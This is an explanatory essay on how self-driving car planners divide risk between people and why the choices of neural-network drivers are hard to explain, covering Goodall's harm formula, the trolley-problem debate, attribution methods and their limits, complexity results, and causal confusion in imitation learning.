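# Explaining the ethical choices of neural networks in self-driving cars

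## What decides when a self-driving car must divide risk between people?

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake. Engineers grade these systems by how much they leave to a human. At Level 2, the software drives while a person watches the road and is ready to take over. At Level 4, no one needs to watch or take over, as long as the car stays within the area and conditions for which its maker has released it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs a Level 4 service, and Tesla sells its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as a Level 2 system.

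In either kind of car, the planner, one part of the driving software, chooses the car's trajectory, meaning its planned path and speed over the next few seconds. Any trajectory takes the car closer to some people and farther from others, so choosing one divides risk between them. Programmers once wrote the rules for this, but neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples, now do much of the work. Their developers often cannot explain in checkable terms why a particular scene led to a particular manoeuvre. This matters much more when the manoeuvre endangers one person to spare another than when the car is choosing a parking space.

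### How a neural network learns to drive

A neural network is a function with a very large number of numerical weights. Each unit in it takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and, in a common design, passes the sum on if it is above zero. The units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, which turn the brightness values of a camera image into a few output numbers. A training program sets the weights automatically. It runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. After enough repetitions the outputs are good, but the network contains no written rule such as "brake for pedestrians".

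In imitation learning, a network is trained on recordings of people driving to reproduce what the drivers did. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) mentions an early case, Carnegie Mellon's ALVINN, a vehicle whose small network learned to steer by watching a human drive for two minutes. Tesla's fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, and the company filters that data for the rare scenes worth training on.

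The other method, reinforcement learning, needs no driver to copy. The network drives, usually in a simulator, and a program awards points for good results and deducts them for bad ones. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, gives a plain account of the mathematics. The car never knows the full state of the street, since its sensors have limits and a van may hide a child, so it works from a belief, meaning a set of probabilities over what might be there. A policy maps each belief to an action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of rewards, in which later rewards count for less:

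$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here each *r* is the reward at one time step and γ is a number between 0 and 1. A policy improves only through mistakes. Roff cites a Carnegie Mellon team that let a drone crash more than 11,500 times while it learned to navigate. Somebody also has to decide beforehand what increases the reward and what reduces it.

### From camera to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out between parked vans 30 metres ahead. Braking firmly, at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 16 metres to stop, so a one-second delay before braking would use up the other 14.

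A modular system handles this in separate parts that pass readable data to one another. Perception turns sensor signals into a list of objects, such as a pedestrian 30 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right of the car's path, walking left at 1.5 metres per second. Prediction estimates what she might do next, such as an 80 per cent chance that she walks on into the lane and a 20 per cent chance that she stops. The planner generates candidate trajectories (hold speed, brake gently, brake hard, brake and steer left) and scores each for collision risk, comfort, traffic law and progress. In this example, hard braking scores best, so control converts that trajectory into brake pressure.

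An engineer can therefore read the object list, the forecast and the scores. If the car braked late for a pedestrian, these records show whether the software failed to detect her, wrongly predicted that she would stand still, or detected her and predicted her movement correctly but gave her too little weight compared with a smooth ride. Only the last fault lies in how the planner values people. The components may still be hard to interpret, since perception in such a system is normally a neural network too, but people can understand the data passed between them.

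An end-to-end model is a network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a trajectory or control commands. In a conference talk, Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI work, described one that takes in camera video and outputs the next action, with no explicit step that finds vehicles or road edges. Elluswamy estimates in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025) that half a minute of input comes to about two billion tokens, the small pieces into which the software cuts its data. The network reduces these to roughly two tokens, the next steering and the next acceleration. In the street with the vans, it turns pixels into a braking command through many layers of numbers to which no one has assigned a meaning.

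Tesla's system can produce readable results, but as side outputs rather than steps toward a driving decision. Engineers can prompt the same network to output a three-dimensional map of occupied space, nearby objects or traffic lights, which Elluswamy says helps with debugging. He also says that only the control actions matter in the car and that everything else is auxiliary. A correct outline of the pedestrian on an engineer's screen shows that the network can produce such an outline, but not that the braking depended on it.

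Tesla gave up readable hand-offs even though Elluswamy concedes that its older modular software was much easier to debug. He argues that the interface between perception and planning loses information, especially about uncertainty, and that human preferences are hard to code. For example, a car might avoid a puddle by briefly crossing into an empty oncoming lane. Someone writing explicit penalties would have to put a number on the splash and another on the oncoming lane, and the right numbers change from scene to scene. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov similarly doubts that anyone could list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

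Some systems combine the two designs. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo told an interviewer that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, not how it is structured, since error signals can pass backwards through several distinct parts. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a hybrid. Its parts exchange embeddings, strings of numbers whose format is learned in training, and the model also outputs objects, their attributes and road elements in structured form. An engineer at Waymo could check whether the pedestrian between the vans was on the object list, but it would remain unclear what else about her the embeddings carried and how much it counted.

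### What the developers use in 2026

The main developers now all put neural networks at the core of their driving software. They differ in how much of that software people can still read and in what is allowed to overrule the network.

Waymo has moved from many small models to a few large ones but rejects a pure end-to-end design. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says one reason is that such a system's decisions are hard to understand. A separate onboard validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and blocks those that fail. Waymo describes this layer as itself AI-based, so it is not purely the usual kind of safety layer, in which hand-written rules can override the planner. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026)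 that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios rightly adds that the standards Waymo recommends to everyone suit the company with the longest record.

By contrast, Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence the company assembled to win European approval for its supervised system, describes a core network that imitates safe human driving. The car's trajectory comes from what Tesla calls a continuous probabilistic optimisation, which the company says does not fit deterministic, rule-based regulation.

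Wayve, a London company that licenses driving software to carmakers, also uses an end-to-end system, though its engine produces a safety map of the traffic and identifies safe paths through it. Nissan plans to sell a van with the system in Japan by March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Reuters that the software was the most advanced but "difficult to peer into", according to Shirouzu's July 2026 report, *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans*. Mercedes-Benz has bought a system for its CLA that combines end-to-end driving with a conventional safety system running in parallel, as Kani describes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*.

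None of this shows which design hurts fewer people. Siddartha Khastgir, who works on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters he would not call either design safer.

### Choices that divide risk

An ethical choice here is a driving choice that divides risk or harm among people. In Goodall's best-known example, adapted from the psychologist Gary Marcus, an automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can swerve left off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving only the car. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right. If the bus corrects its course, nobody gets hurt, but the bus has drifted so far that this is unlikely. Otherwise the two collide at the corner, which causes worse injuries than the head-on crash would.

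To compare such options Goodall offers a formula, which he himself calls primitive:

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

*X* is the set of possible outcomes of one trajectory, and *x* is any one of them. *P(x | X)* is the probability of *x* if the car takes that trajectory. *s(x)* is the severity of *x*, a single number used for every harm from a dented door to a death. The software multiplies each outcome's severity by its probability, adds the products, and chooses the trajectory with the lowest total.

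The car's choice can depend on both the number of people at risk and how the designer scores their injuries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a severe injury scores 10, a moderate one 4 and a minor one 1, and that the car carries one person and the bus only its driver. Leaving the bridge scores 10. The head-on crash scores 8, because both people are moderately injured. Squeezing past has a 90 per cent chance of two severe injuries, so it scores 18. The car chooses the lowest score and hits the bus. If the bus also carries ten passengers, who would each suffer a minor injury in any collision, the head-on crash scores 18 and squeezing past scores 27, so the car drives its own occupant off the bridge. It would do the same with no passengers in the bus if the designer scored a severe injury 7 instead of 10.

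According to Goodall, the technical difficulty is estimating the probabilities, and the moral difficulty is choosing a value for *s*. Better sensors improve the estimate of whether the bus will swing back, but they can't determine how many minor injuries equal a severe one or whether it matters, as he asks, that the passengers are children.

The formula also applies on an ordinary road. A car coming up behind a cyclist on a two-lane street must decide how much room to leave when it passes. An extra half metre protects the cyclist if she wobbles, but it brings the car closer to oncoming traffic, which shifts some of the risk to its passengers and the people in the other lane. Waiting behind her avoids these risks but delays the passengers. Suppose the wider pass lowers the chance of killing the cyclist by one in fifty million. That is too small to notice on a single trip, but a fleet that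 passes cyclists a hundred million times a year would kill two fewer of them, before counting any deaths the wider passes caused in the other lane.

### Whether crash dilemmas mislead

The bridge case resembles the trolley problem, which philosophers have debated since the 1960s. In that problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Journalists and scholars quickly applied it to self-driving cars, which many people in the field regret.

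One complaint is that such choices are rare. In the 2009 American figures Goodall tabulates, one vehicle was in a fatal crash for every 65 million miles driven. At that rate, about three vehicles would have been in fatal crashes over Waymo's 200 million driverless miles, and presumably only some of them would have had a choice of whom to endanger. But software cannot prevent every crash. Goodall imagines a faultless automated car at a red light, boxed in by the queue, with a distracted truck driver coming up behind.

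Roff's more basic objection is that a car faces a different kind of decision from the bystander in a trolley case. The bystander makes one decision and knows for certain what will follow, while a car makes a long sequence of decisions based on probabilities, each of which changes what it can do next. The car would handle a trolley case well only if engineers had trained it on hundreds or thousands of similar ones, and to do that they would already need to know the right answer. She argues that surveys cannot supply it, because they report what people think, which may differ from what morality requires. Roff still sees moral questions in the objectives and rewards that engineers choose.

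Roff reports that the philosopher Patrick Lin defends the thought experiments because they isolate assumptions, such as whether numbers matter or whether killing is worse than letting die, and because programmers, unlike a startled driver, have time to think these through. Lin seems right about what the cases are for, but that does not make them realistic descriptions of driving. Part of Roff's criticism does not apply to Goodall's bridge case, since its outcomes are uncertain and the formula weighs them by probability, but the case is still one dramatic moment.

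A self-driving car divides risk between people during ordinary driving, whenever it passes a cyclist, chooses a following distance or sets its speed near a school. One of the exemptions Tesla seeks in Europe would let its car exceed the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic, which would affect anyone crossing the road. Elluswamy wrote, in a post that Teslarati quotes, that self-driving cars are "constantly subject to mini-trolley problems". In his talk he replayed an old failure in which a Tesla had gone perhaps too close to a pedestrian, then showed a newer network moving aside as soon as the person emerged from behind a parked car. Neither version crashed, but the newer one left the pedestrian more room and therefore a smaller share of the risk.

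On this reading, Roff and her opponents disagree less than they seem to, because both place the ethical choice in the car's standing policy rather than in its response to an emergency. Roff, writing in 2018, had in mind engineers who write a reward, which an outsider could at least ask to see. Some networks now learn by imitating drivers, so much of their policy comes from recordings, and there may be no written statement of it to request.

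### Explanation, justification and Goodall's problem

People who ask why a car did something may want an explanation of what caused the choice or a justification of why it was acceptable.

Suppose a self-driving car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Goodall points out that software that minimises expected harm will steer towards the rider with the helmet, because he is more likely to survive. If the planner uses Goodall's formula, its choice can be fully explained, because the log records the expected harm of each option and anyone can check the calculation. But the rider's family would still have no justification for why his precaution made him the target. If the car instead has a neural planner, and it brakes in a straight line and hits whichever rider is in front, the company has a reasonable justification, since drivers are generally supposed to brake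 and keep their lane. But the actual cause may have been quite different. For example, a shadow across the next lane may have produced the same numbers inside the network as a wall would have.

The formula's decisions are easy to explain, even if people dispute whether they are justified, but a neural network's decisions come without an explanation. Goodall pointed this out in 2014, when no one was selling a car that drove this way. Neural networks, he wrote, are "unable to explain in a comprehensible form" how a decision followed from the input data. He contrasted them with decision trees, whose logic a reader can follow branch by branch. He worried that engineers who do not know why a car went wrong cannot make sure that it won't happen again. He also worried about trust, since a manufacturer could hide a bias towards its own passengers in the network's weights. Motional, which develops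 driverless cars, still describes neural networks as not readily available for introspection.

Goodall's remedy has three phases. Phase 1 uses only rules, which developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists would agree on openly: injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and vulnerable road users come first. A separate safety metric would decide between options that lead to similar injuries, and if the rules conflict or don't cover a situation, the car would brake and evade. In Phase 2, people would score the outcomes of simulated and recorded crashes as more or less ethical, without the time pressure of a real crash. A neural network would learn from these scores but still have to follow the Phase 1 rules. Goodall preferred this to having the network imitate drivers, because a frightened driver may shove another car into oncoming traffic to save himself, and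 the network could learn to do the same.

Waymo's system, which puts a learned driver inside a checking layer, loosely resembles Phase 2. Waymo says the layer's checks include physical limits, traffic law and collision risk, but it mentions no public agreement on whom to protect first.

Phase 3 requires an explanation in natural language. Goodall hoped to produce it through rule extraction, a family of methods that translate a trained network into symbolic rules, which software can then turn into sentences. He expected the rules to misstate some decisions and to become too complex to be useful for others. Elluswamy now says that engineers can ask Tesla's network in plain words why it made a decision, though the car does not need to produce that answer to drive.

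## Why is it hard to trace a network's choice back to its input?

A neural network is opaque when nobody can trace its outputs to its inputs in terms a person can follow and check. The difficulty is in turning the network's arithmetic into an answer to "why did the car brake?", and it arises even in a single unit with two inputs. Secrecy is not the cause, because an engineer with access to the network can read every weight and replay every multiplication that led to the braking command.

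### One unit, two inputs

Take a unit that computes

$$\text{output} = \max(0,\ a + b - 1)$$

where *a* is 1 if a pedestrian is ahead, *b* is 1 if the road is wet, and each is 0 otherwise. An output of 1 makes the car brake earlier than usual. With a pedestrian ahead on a wet road, the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. How much of the credit goes to the pedestrian, and how much to the rain?

An obvious test is to remove each input in turn. Without the pedestrian the output falls to 0, and on a dry road it also falls to 0. Each input therefore seems responsible for the whole output, so their contributions add up to twice the output. But if we start from an empty, dry street, adding only a pedestrian gives max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0, and adding only a wet road also gives 0, so neither input seems to contribute anything.

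The Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members, averages how much each input changes the output over every order in which the inputs could be added. If the output is 1 when a pedestrian and a wet road are both present and 0 otherwise, the input added first contributes 0 and the one added second contributes 1. Each input comes second in one of the two orders, so each contributes one half on average, and the halves add up to the output.

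All three answers are correct, but to different questions. Taking the rain away shows that the car would not have braked early on a dry road. Adding the rain to an empty street shows that a wet road alone is not enough. The Shapley value divides the output of 1 fairly between the inputs, so that their shares add up to the total. Someone who wants to know whether the rain mattered needs the removal test, because two units can have the same Shapley values and still respond differently when the rain is removed. For example, a unit that computes (*a* + *b*)/2 also outputs 1 for a pedestrian on a wet road, and each input's share is again one half. But on a dry road its output would drop only to one half, while the original unit's would drop to 0.

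In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) make two such measurements separately. In the first, they switch one factor on while all the others are at zero. In the second, they swap one factor while the others keep their actual values. They then train a network built around human concepts so that the factors' contributions simply add together, which would make the two measurements agree. Strict additivity would rule out the unit above, in which neither input has an effect without the other.

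### From two inputs to a million pixels

A camera supplies the network with pixels rather than an input called "pedestrian ahead", and deleting one pixel changes almost nothing. Deleting all the pixels that show a pedestrian means replacing them with something else, such as a black patch, and the network was probably never trained on streets with black patches. If the car then stops braking, the cause may be the pedestrian's absence or the patch. Rountree and colleagues object more generally that removing a feature can change a prediction without establishing that the feature was responsible.

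The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Two on-off inputs have four combinations, and twenty have just over a million. If an engineer could only keep or delete each pixel of a one-megapixel frame, the number of possible frames would have 301,030 digits.

The units themselves also make a choice hard to trace. The small unit outputs 0 until *a* + *b* passes 1, and *a* + *b* − 1 after that. In a network with millions of such units, each frame switches some on and leaves others off. As long as that pattern holds, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum of pixel values, which an engineer could print out exactly. But the sum would have a million unlabeled terms, and it might not apply to the next frame, when a few units switch.

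Researchers therefore summarise the network's computation with post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model is finished. One type, called an attribution, assigns each input a share of the credit for an output.

### What the common methods compute

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that mattered most. In the simplest version, software runs the network on a frame, picks one output *S*, such as the strength of braking, and works backwards through the layers to find how much *S* would change if each pixel became slightly brighter:

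$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

This is the gradient with respect to the pixels, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, computes gradients at a late layer of the network. It averages them over each of that layer's feature maps, adds the maps together in proportion to those averages, and keeps only the positive part. The result is a heat map with a few coarse blobs that a person can take in quickly.

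An engineer might use a heat map to see whether braking depended on the pedestrian or on the parked van beside her. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) pairs a heat map with a reason in words. Its network takes a dashcam image and chooses among four actions, such as "stop", and 21 reasons, such as a pedestrian in the way. The network's score depends on how often the action and the reason both match the dataset. This is a stricter test than scoring the action alone, but a network could still give the expected reason when something else in the image made it stop.

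Gradients have a known weakness. When a pedestrian is so obvious that the braking output has levelled off, making her pixels a little brighter changes nothing, and the map can go blank where she stands. Integrated gradients get round this by following the output all the way from a baseline, usually a black image, to the real frame. Software blends the two images in small steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel and its baseline:

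$$\text{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - \bar{x}_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

Here *x̄* is the baseline, *j* is the pixel, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real frame. In the two-input unit, with a baseline of no pedestrian and a dry road, both gradients are 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second. Each input therefore gets half the credit, as with the Shapley value.

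The shares always add up to the difference between the output for the real frame and the output for the baseline. If a car brakes at 0.8 of full strength, and the network would give 0.1 for a black image, an engineer can add up the shares inside the cyclist's outline and report how much of the 0.7 difference falls there. But the shares depend on which baseline the engineer chooses. With a black baseline, a completely black pixel matches the baseline, so its share is zero however much the network relies on it. A pedestrian in a black coat at night could be the whole reason for the braking and hardly appear in the attribution.

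Shapley values suit a planner that receives a short list of readable inputs. The widely used SHAP software starts from a quantity *v(S)*, the average output when the inputs in the set *S* keep their actual values and the others vary. For *n* inputs, the share of input *j* is

$$\Phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

where *S* runs over every set of the other inputs and |*S*| is the number of inputs in it. The fraction is the proportion of all arrival orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*. With ten inputs there are 1,024 sets to evaluate. For images the exact sum is out of reach, so the software blocks out groups of pixels and approximates.

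Whoever explains a choice must also decide how the other inputs should vary, and *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes two common options. Suppose a planner receives both "road wet" and "wipers on" but uses only the road input. One version of SHAP draws the missing inputs independently of the known ones, so it averages over unlikely scenes, such as wipers running on a dry road. The other draws them from situations where the known inputs are similar. "Wipers on" then makes a wet road likely, which raises the expected output, so the wipers get credit although the planner ignores them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that found this version can give irrelevant inputs large shares of the credit.

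A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the model to choose otherwise, without assigning each input a share of the decision. For example, it might state that the car would have kept its speed if the pedestrian had stood two metres farther from the kerb. To find such an explanation, software changes the input, runs the network again, and searches for the smallest change that alters the decision. These explanations are easy to read, but one decision may have several. For the two-input unit, "if the road had been dry" and "if there had been no pedestrian" are both correct, and the changes they describe are equally small. When the input is pixels, a faint pattern across the frame may count as a smaller change than moving a person, unless the engineer restricts the search to changes that could happen in a street.

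### Heat maps of a scrambled network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a simple test of whether a convincing heat map, such as one that covers the pedestrian, depends on the network at all. They took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random numbers, block by block, starting at the output and working back in 17 stages. They redrew the heat map after each stage. Since the weights hold everything the network has learned, a map that explains the trained network should change drastically.

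The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works backward through the network and produces sharp pictures, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible after many blocks had become random, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their shares stayed similar. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the output, were scrambled almost at once, which a person looking only at the picture would have missed.

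In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels before training. The network memorised the wrong labels, reaching more than 95 per cent accuracy on its training images but doing no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted the strokes of a handwritten digit, so the network appeared to have used them to reach a sensible answer.

This is probably because some methods mostly find edges. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model, and the two looked very similar. On a grey road, the sharpest edges often belong to the pedestrian, so an edge detector would outline her even if the network ignored her.

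A method that fails the test is useless for finding faults in a particular network, but passing the test proves much less. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats it as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) improves a gradient method so that the shape of the digit disappears when the labels are random. Researchers still run the test on newer designs, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), where the maps changed a great deal once the weights were random.

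Adebayo and colleagues tested only image classifiers, which name what is in a picture, but a driving network also has to locate people. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) tests networks that draw boxes around objects, including people. How much the saliency maps changed as the weights were randomized depended on the detector. With one method, the map still highlighted parts of the person after some of the weights were random. So a carmaker cannot rely on results from another network and would have to repeat the test on its own.

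### When the shares carry no information

Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether a person can use attributions to predict what a network would do if its input were slightly different. They proved that for a large family of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, such predictions may be no better than random guessing.

Two planners can respond differently to a pedestrian and still have the same attribution. Suppose each has one input, the distance to the pedestrian, and brakes at 0.6 of full strength at 10 metres and at 0.1 in the baseline case of 60 metres. The attribution divides the difference in braking among the inputs, so distance gets all 0.5. At 9 metres, the first planner brakes at 0.7 and the second at 0.5. The second is dangerous, but the attribution doesn't show this because it depends only on the braking at 10 and 60 metres.

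The theorem extends this to many inputs, under several conditions. The method must be complete, meaning that its shares add up to the difference from the baseline. It must also be linear: if a model is just a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input's share must be what its own function would earn alone. The baseline has to include cases outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. And the family of possible models has to be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with bent straight lines elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks are. Under these conditions, for any rule that reads a behaviour off an attribution,

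$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the rule's worst-case chance of recognising the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. A coin toss scores one half on both. If a rule has at least a 90 per cent chance of recognising any planner that brakes harder for a nearer pedestrian, it will be wrong at least 90 per cent of the time about some planner that doesn't.

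The proof shows only that the problem arises for some planner, and trained networks might never be like that planner. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five sets of tabular data, such as credit applications, and three sets of small images. They changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range and compared the network's response with what the attribution suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the network's behaviour near the case, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing.

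The image result is limited evidence about driving because the networks were small and each test concerned a single pixel, whereas an engineer looking at a heat map usually wants to know about a region, such as a whole cyclist. Still, it shows that a precise-looking number on a pixel deserves little trust.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then running the network many times to answer it. In their example, they ask whether changing ten inputs by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs, so this works for narrow questions. An engineer who suspects that a car leaves helmeted cyclists less room could add and remove helmets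 in thousands of recorded frames and compare the trajectories. If the edited frames look real, this would answer the engineer's question much better than a heat map with a bright spot on a helmet.

Günther and colleagues extend the doubt beyond methods whose shares add up. They start from all the models that could have produced the decision and ask how far an explanation narrows them down. They call an explanation informative only if the remaining models are less complex as a group, meaning less able to fit random noise. If we assume only that the model is a smooth function, neither gradients nor counterfactual explanations are informative. SHAP is uninformative even for decision trees, unless the trees are shallow.

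Counterfactual explanations become informative if the developer can guarantee a limit on how fast the output changes with the input. For example, if the car would have kept its speed with the pedestrian two metres farther away, the limit also constrains what it would do at two and a half metres. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still applies to SHAP and integrated gradients under the same limit. Another remedy is an explanation that holds for a whole region around the case instead of a single point.

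Günther and colleagues conclude that without such additions current explanations of single decisions are "meaningless". That is too strong for a counterfactual explanation that someone has verified by running the network, because the explanation is still true of this car in this street and, by their own definition, rules out some models. But it cannot be used to predict how the car will treat the next pedestrian. The proofs also concern tabular data, and the paper leaves the consequences for images to future work.

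### How hard the questions are for a computer

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how much computing it takes to find exact explanations. They considered four questions about a single decision by a model with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, such as "brake". Two of the questions involve a sufficient reason, which is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other inputs are. For the two-input unit, the only sufficient reason for early braking is the pedestrian and the wet road together.

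| Question about one decision to brake | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs would have to change for the car not to brake? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs guarantee braking, whatever the rest? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the shortest list of inputs that guarantees braking? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, in how many of the remaining cases would it brake? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

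"Fast" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but every known way of finding one can take time that grows exponentially. For the coNP-complete problem, a single counterexample quickly proves that the inputs do not guarantee braking, but proving that no counterexample exists may take exponentially long. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, because even checking a candidate is hard, and that the #P-complete counting problems are harder again.

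For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, it is easy to find the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision. Software sorts the inputs by how strongly they supported the decision and flips them, starting with the strongest, until the decision changes. This method fails for networks because their inputs interact. For example, the unit max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) acts as a logical AND, and max(0, 1 − *a*) acts as a logical NOT. Barceló and colleagues can combine such units into a network that imitates any logical circuit, so a question about a network can encode any problem that a circuit can express.

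The results support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than networks, with exceptions. The shortest sufficient reason is hard to find even for a decision tree, and counting is as hard for a linear model as for a network. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) restates these findings and adds that the hardness extends to ensembles of trees, which combine the outputs of many trees. *Hard to Explain* (2024) argues that a useful explanation should consider only realistic scenes, not a pedestrian floating above the road. But if a neural network is used to identify realistic scenes, explaining even a simple model becomes as hard as explaining a network.

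All of this concerns the worst case. "NP-complete" means that no known method is fast for every network, including ones designed to encode a puzzle. It doesn't show that a particular driving network is hard to explain, and Barceló and colleagues call for an analysis closer to practice. The number of inputs also matters. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, a computer can try all of the roughly one billion combinations, but with 300 there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. A fast method also doesn't guarantee a result that a person would understand, since a computer can quickly answer most of these questions about a tree with a million branches, which nobody could read.

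*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that even approximating the shortest sufficient reason is intractable for networks, and proposes training networks to produce short reasons themselves. A more modest aim is a list of inputs from which none can be dropped, although a different list may be shorter. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) computes such lists with verifiers, programs that prove what a network will do for every input in a given range. One can start with all the inputs fixed, let one vary at a time, and drop it from the list if the verifier proves that the decision cannot change. For a driving frame, the result might be a patch of pixels that guarantees the label "pedestrian" however the rest of the picture varies within the allowed range.

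Each step needs a proof, and each proof takes a lot of computation. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), verifiers have improved quickly but still do not scale to state-of-the-art networks. The paper's method cuts the worst-case number of proofs from exponential to linear for networks that combine their inputs in a suitably restricted way. This helps developers who are willing to choose a network structure that makes explanation easier, but not those who already have a large end-to-end model.

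### Braking because of the brake light

Even a perfect attribution would trace a choice only as far as the network's input. A network that learned by imitation may respond to something in that input that was never the human driver's reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a camera that records both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these recordings can learn to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking and not its cause.

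Training would reward a network for copying the light that comes on when the driver brakes. Suppose a driver brakes for three seconds and the camera takes ten frames a second. The light is already on in 29 of the 30 braking frames. A network that simply copies the light gets those 29 right and misses only the first, when the car has to start braking for the pedestrian. When the network drives by itself, no human turns the light on, so the network doesn't brake.

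The recordings alone may not reveal the mistake, because the hazard and the light occur together in nearly every frame. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard as a hidden common cause, which makes the driver brake and also turns on the light. A good heat map could help by showing a bright spot on the dashboard. That would be a faithful explanation, one that identifies what actually produced the output, and it would reveal that the network brakes for a bad reason. But many misleading cues, such as the car's own recent speed, do not appear in the image. Relying on speed leads to the inertia problem, in which a stopped car may fail to set off again because stationary cars in the recordings mostly stay stationary. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) tries to fix this problem.

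De Haan and colleagues used the dashboard light as an illustration and ran their experiments on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games, not on a car. In each, one network received the normal scene and another also received the expert's previous action, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both networks predicted the expert's choices almost perfectly on recordings they had not trained on. When the networks had to act on their own, the one with the extra information either needed far more examples to do as well or failed completely. In Pong, it played worse than the other network even though it predicted the expert's choices more accurately.

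De Haan and colleagues reproduce driving results by Wang and colleagues from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that also received the car's past path predicted recorded driving better than one that did not, but it drove worse on the virtual road. It went only a little more than half as far and averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other network. The collision counts varied widely, so their exact ratio means little, but the network without the past path also did better on distance and human interventions.

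De Haan and colleagues propose solving this problem by experiment. They train one network that can act on any subset of the factors in a scene, then run it with different subsets in the simulator. They treat subsets that earn more reward as more likely to contain the true causes. If an expert is available, they can instead ask what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions. In the two control tasks, a few dozen trials were enough to find the right factors. In Pong, the network came to rely on the ball and the paddles and to ignore the number in the corner.

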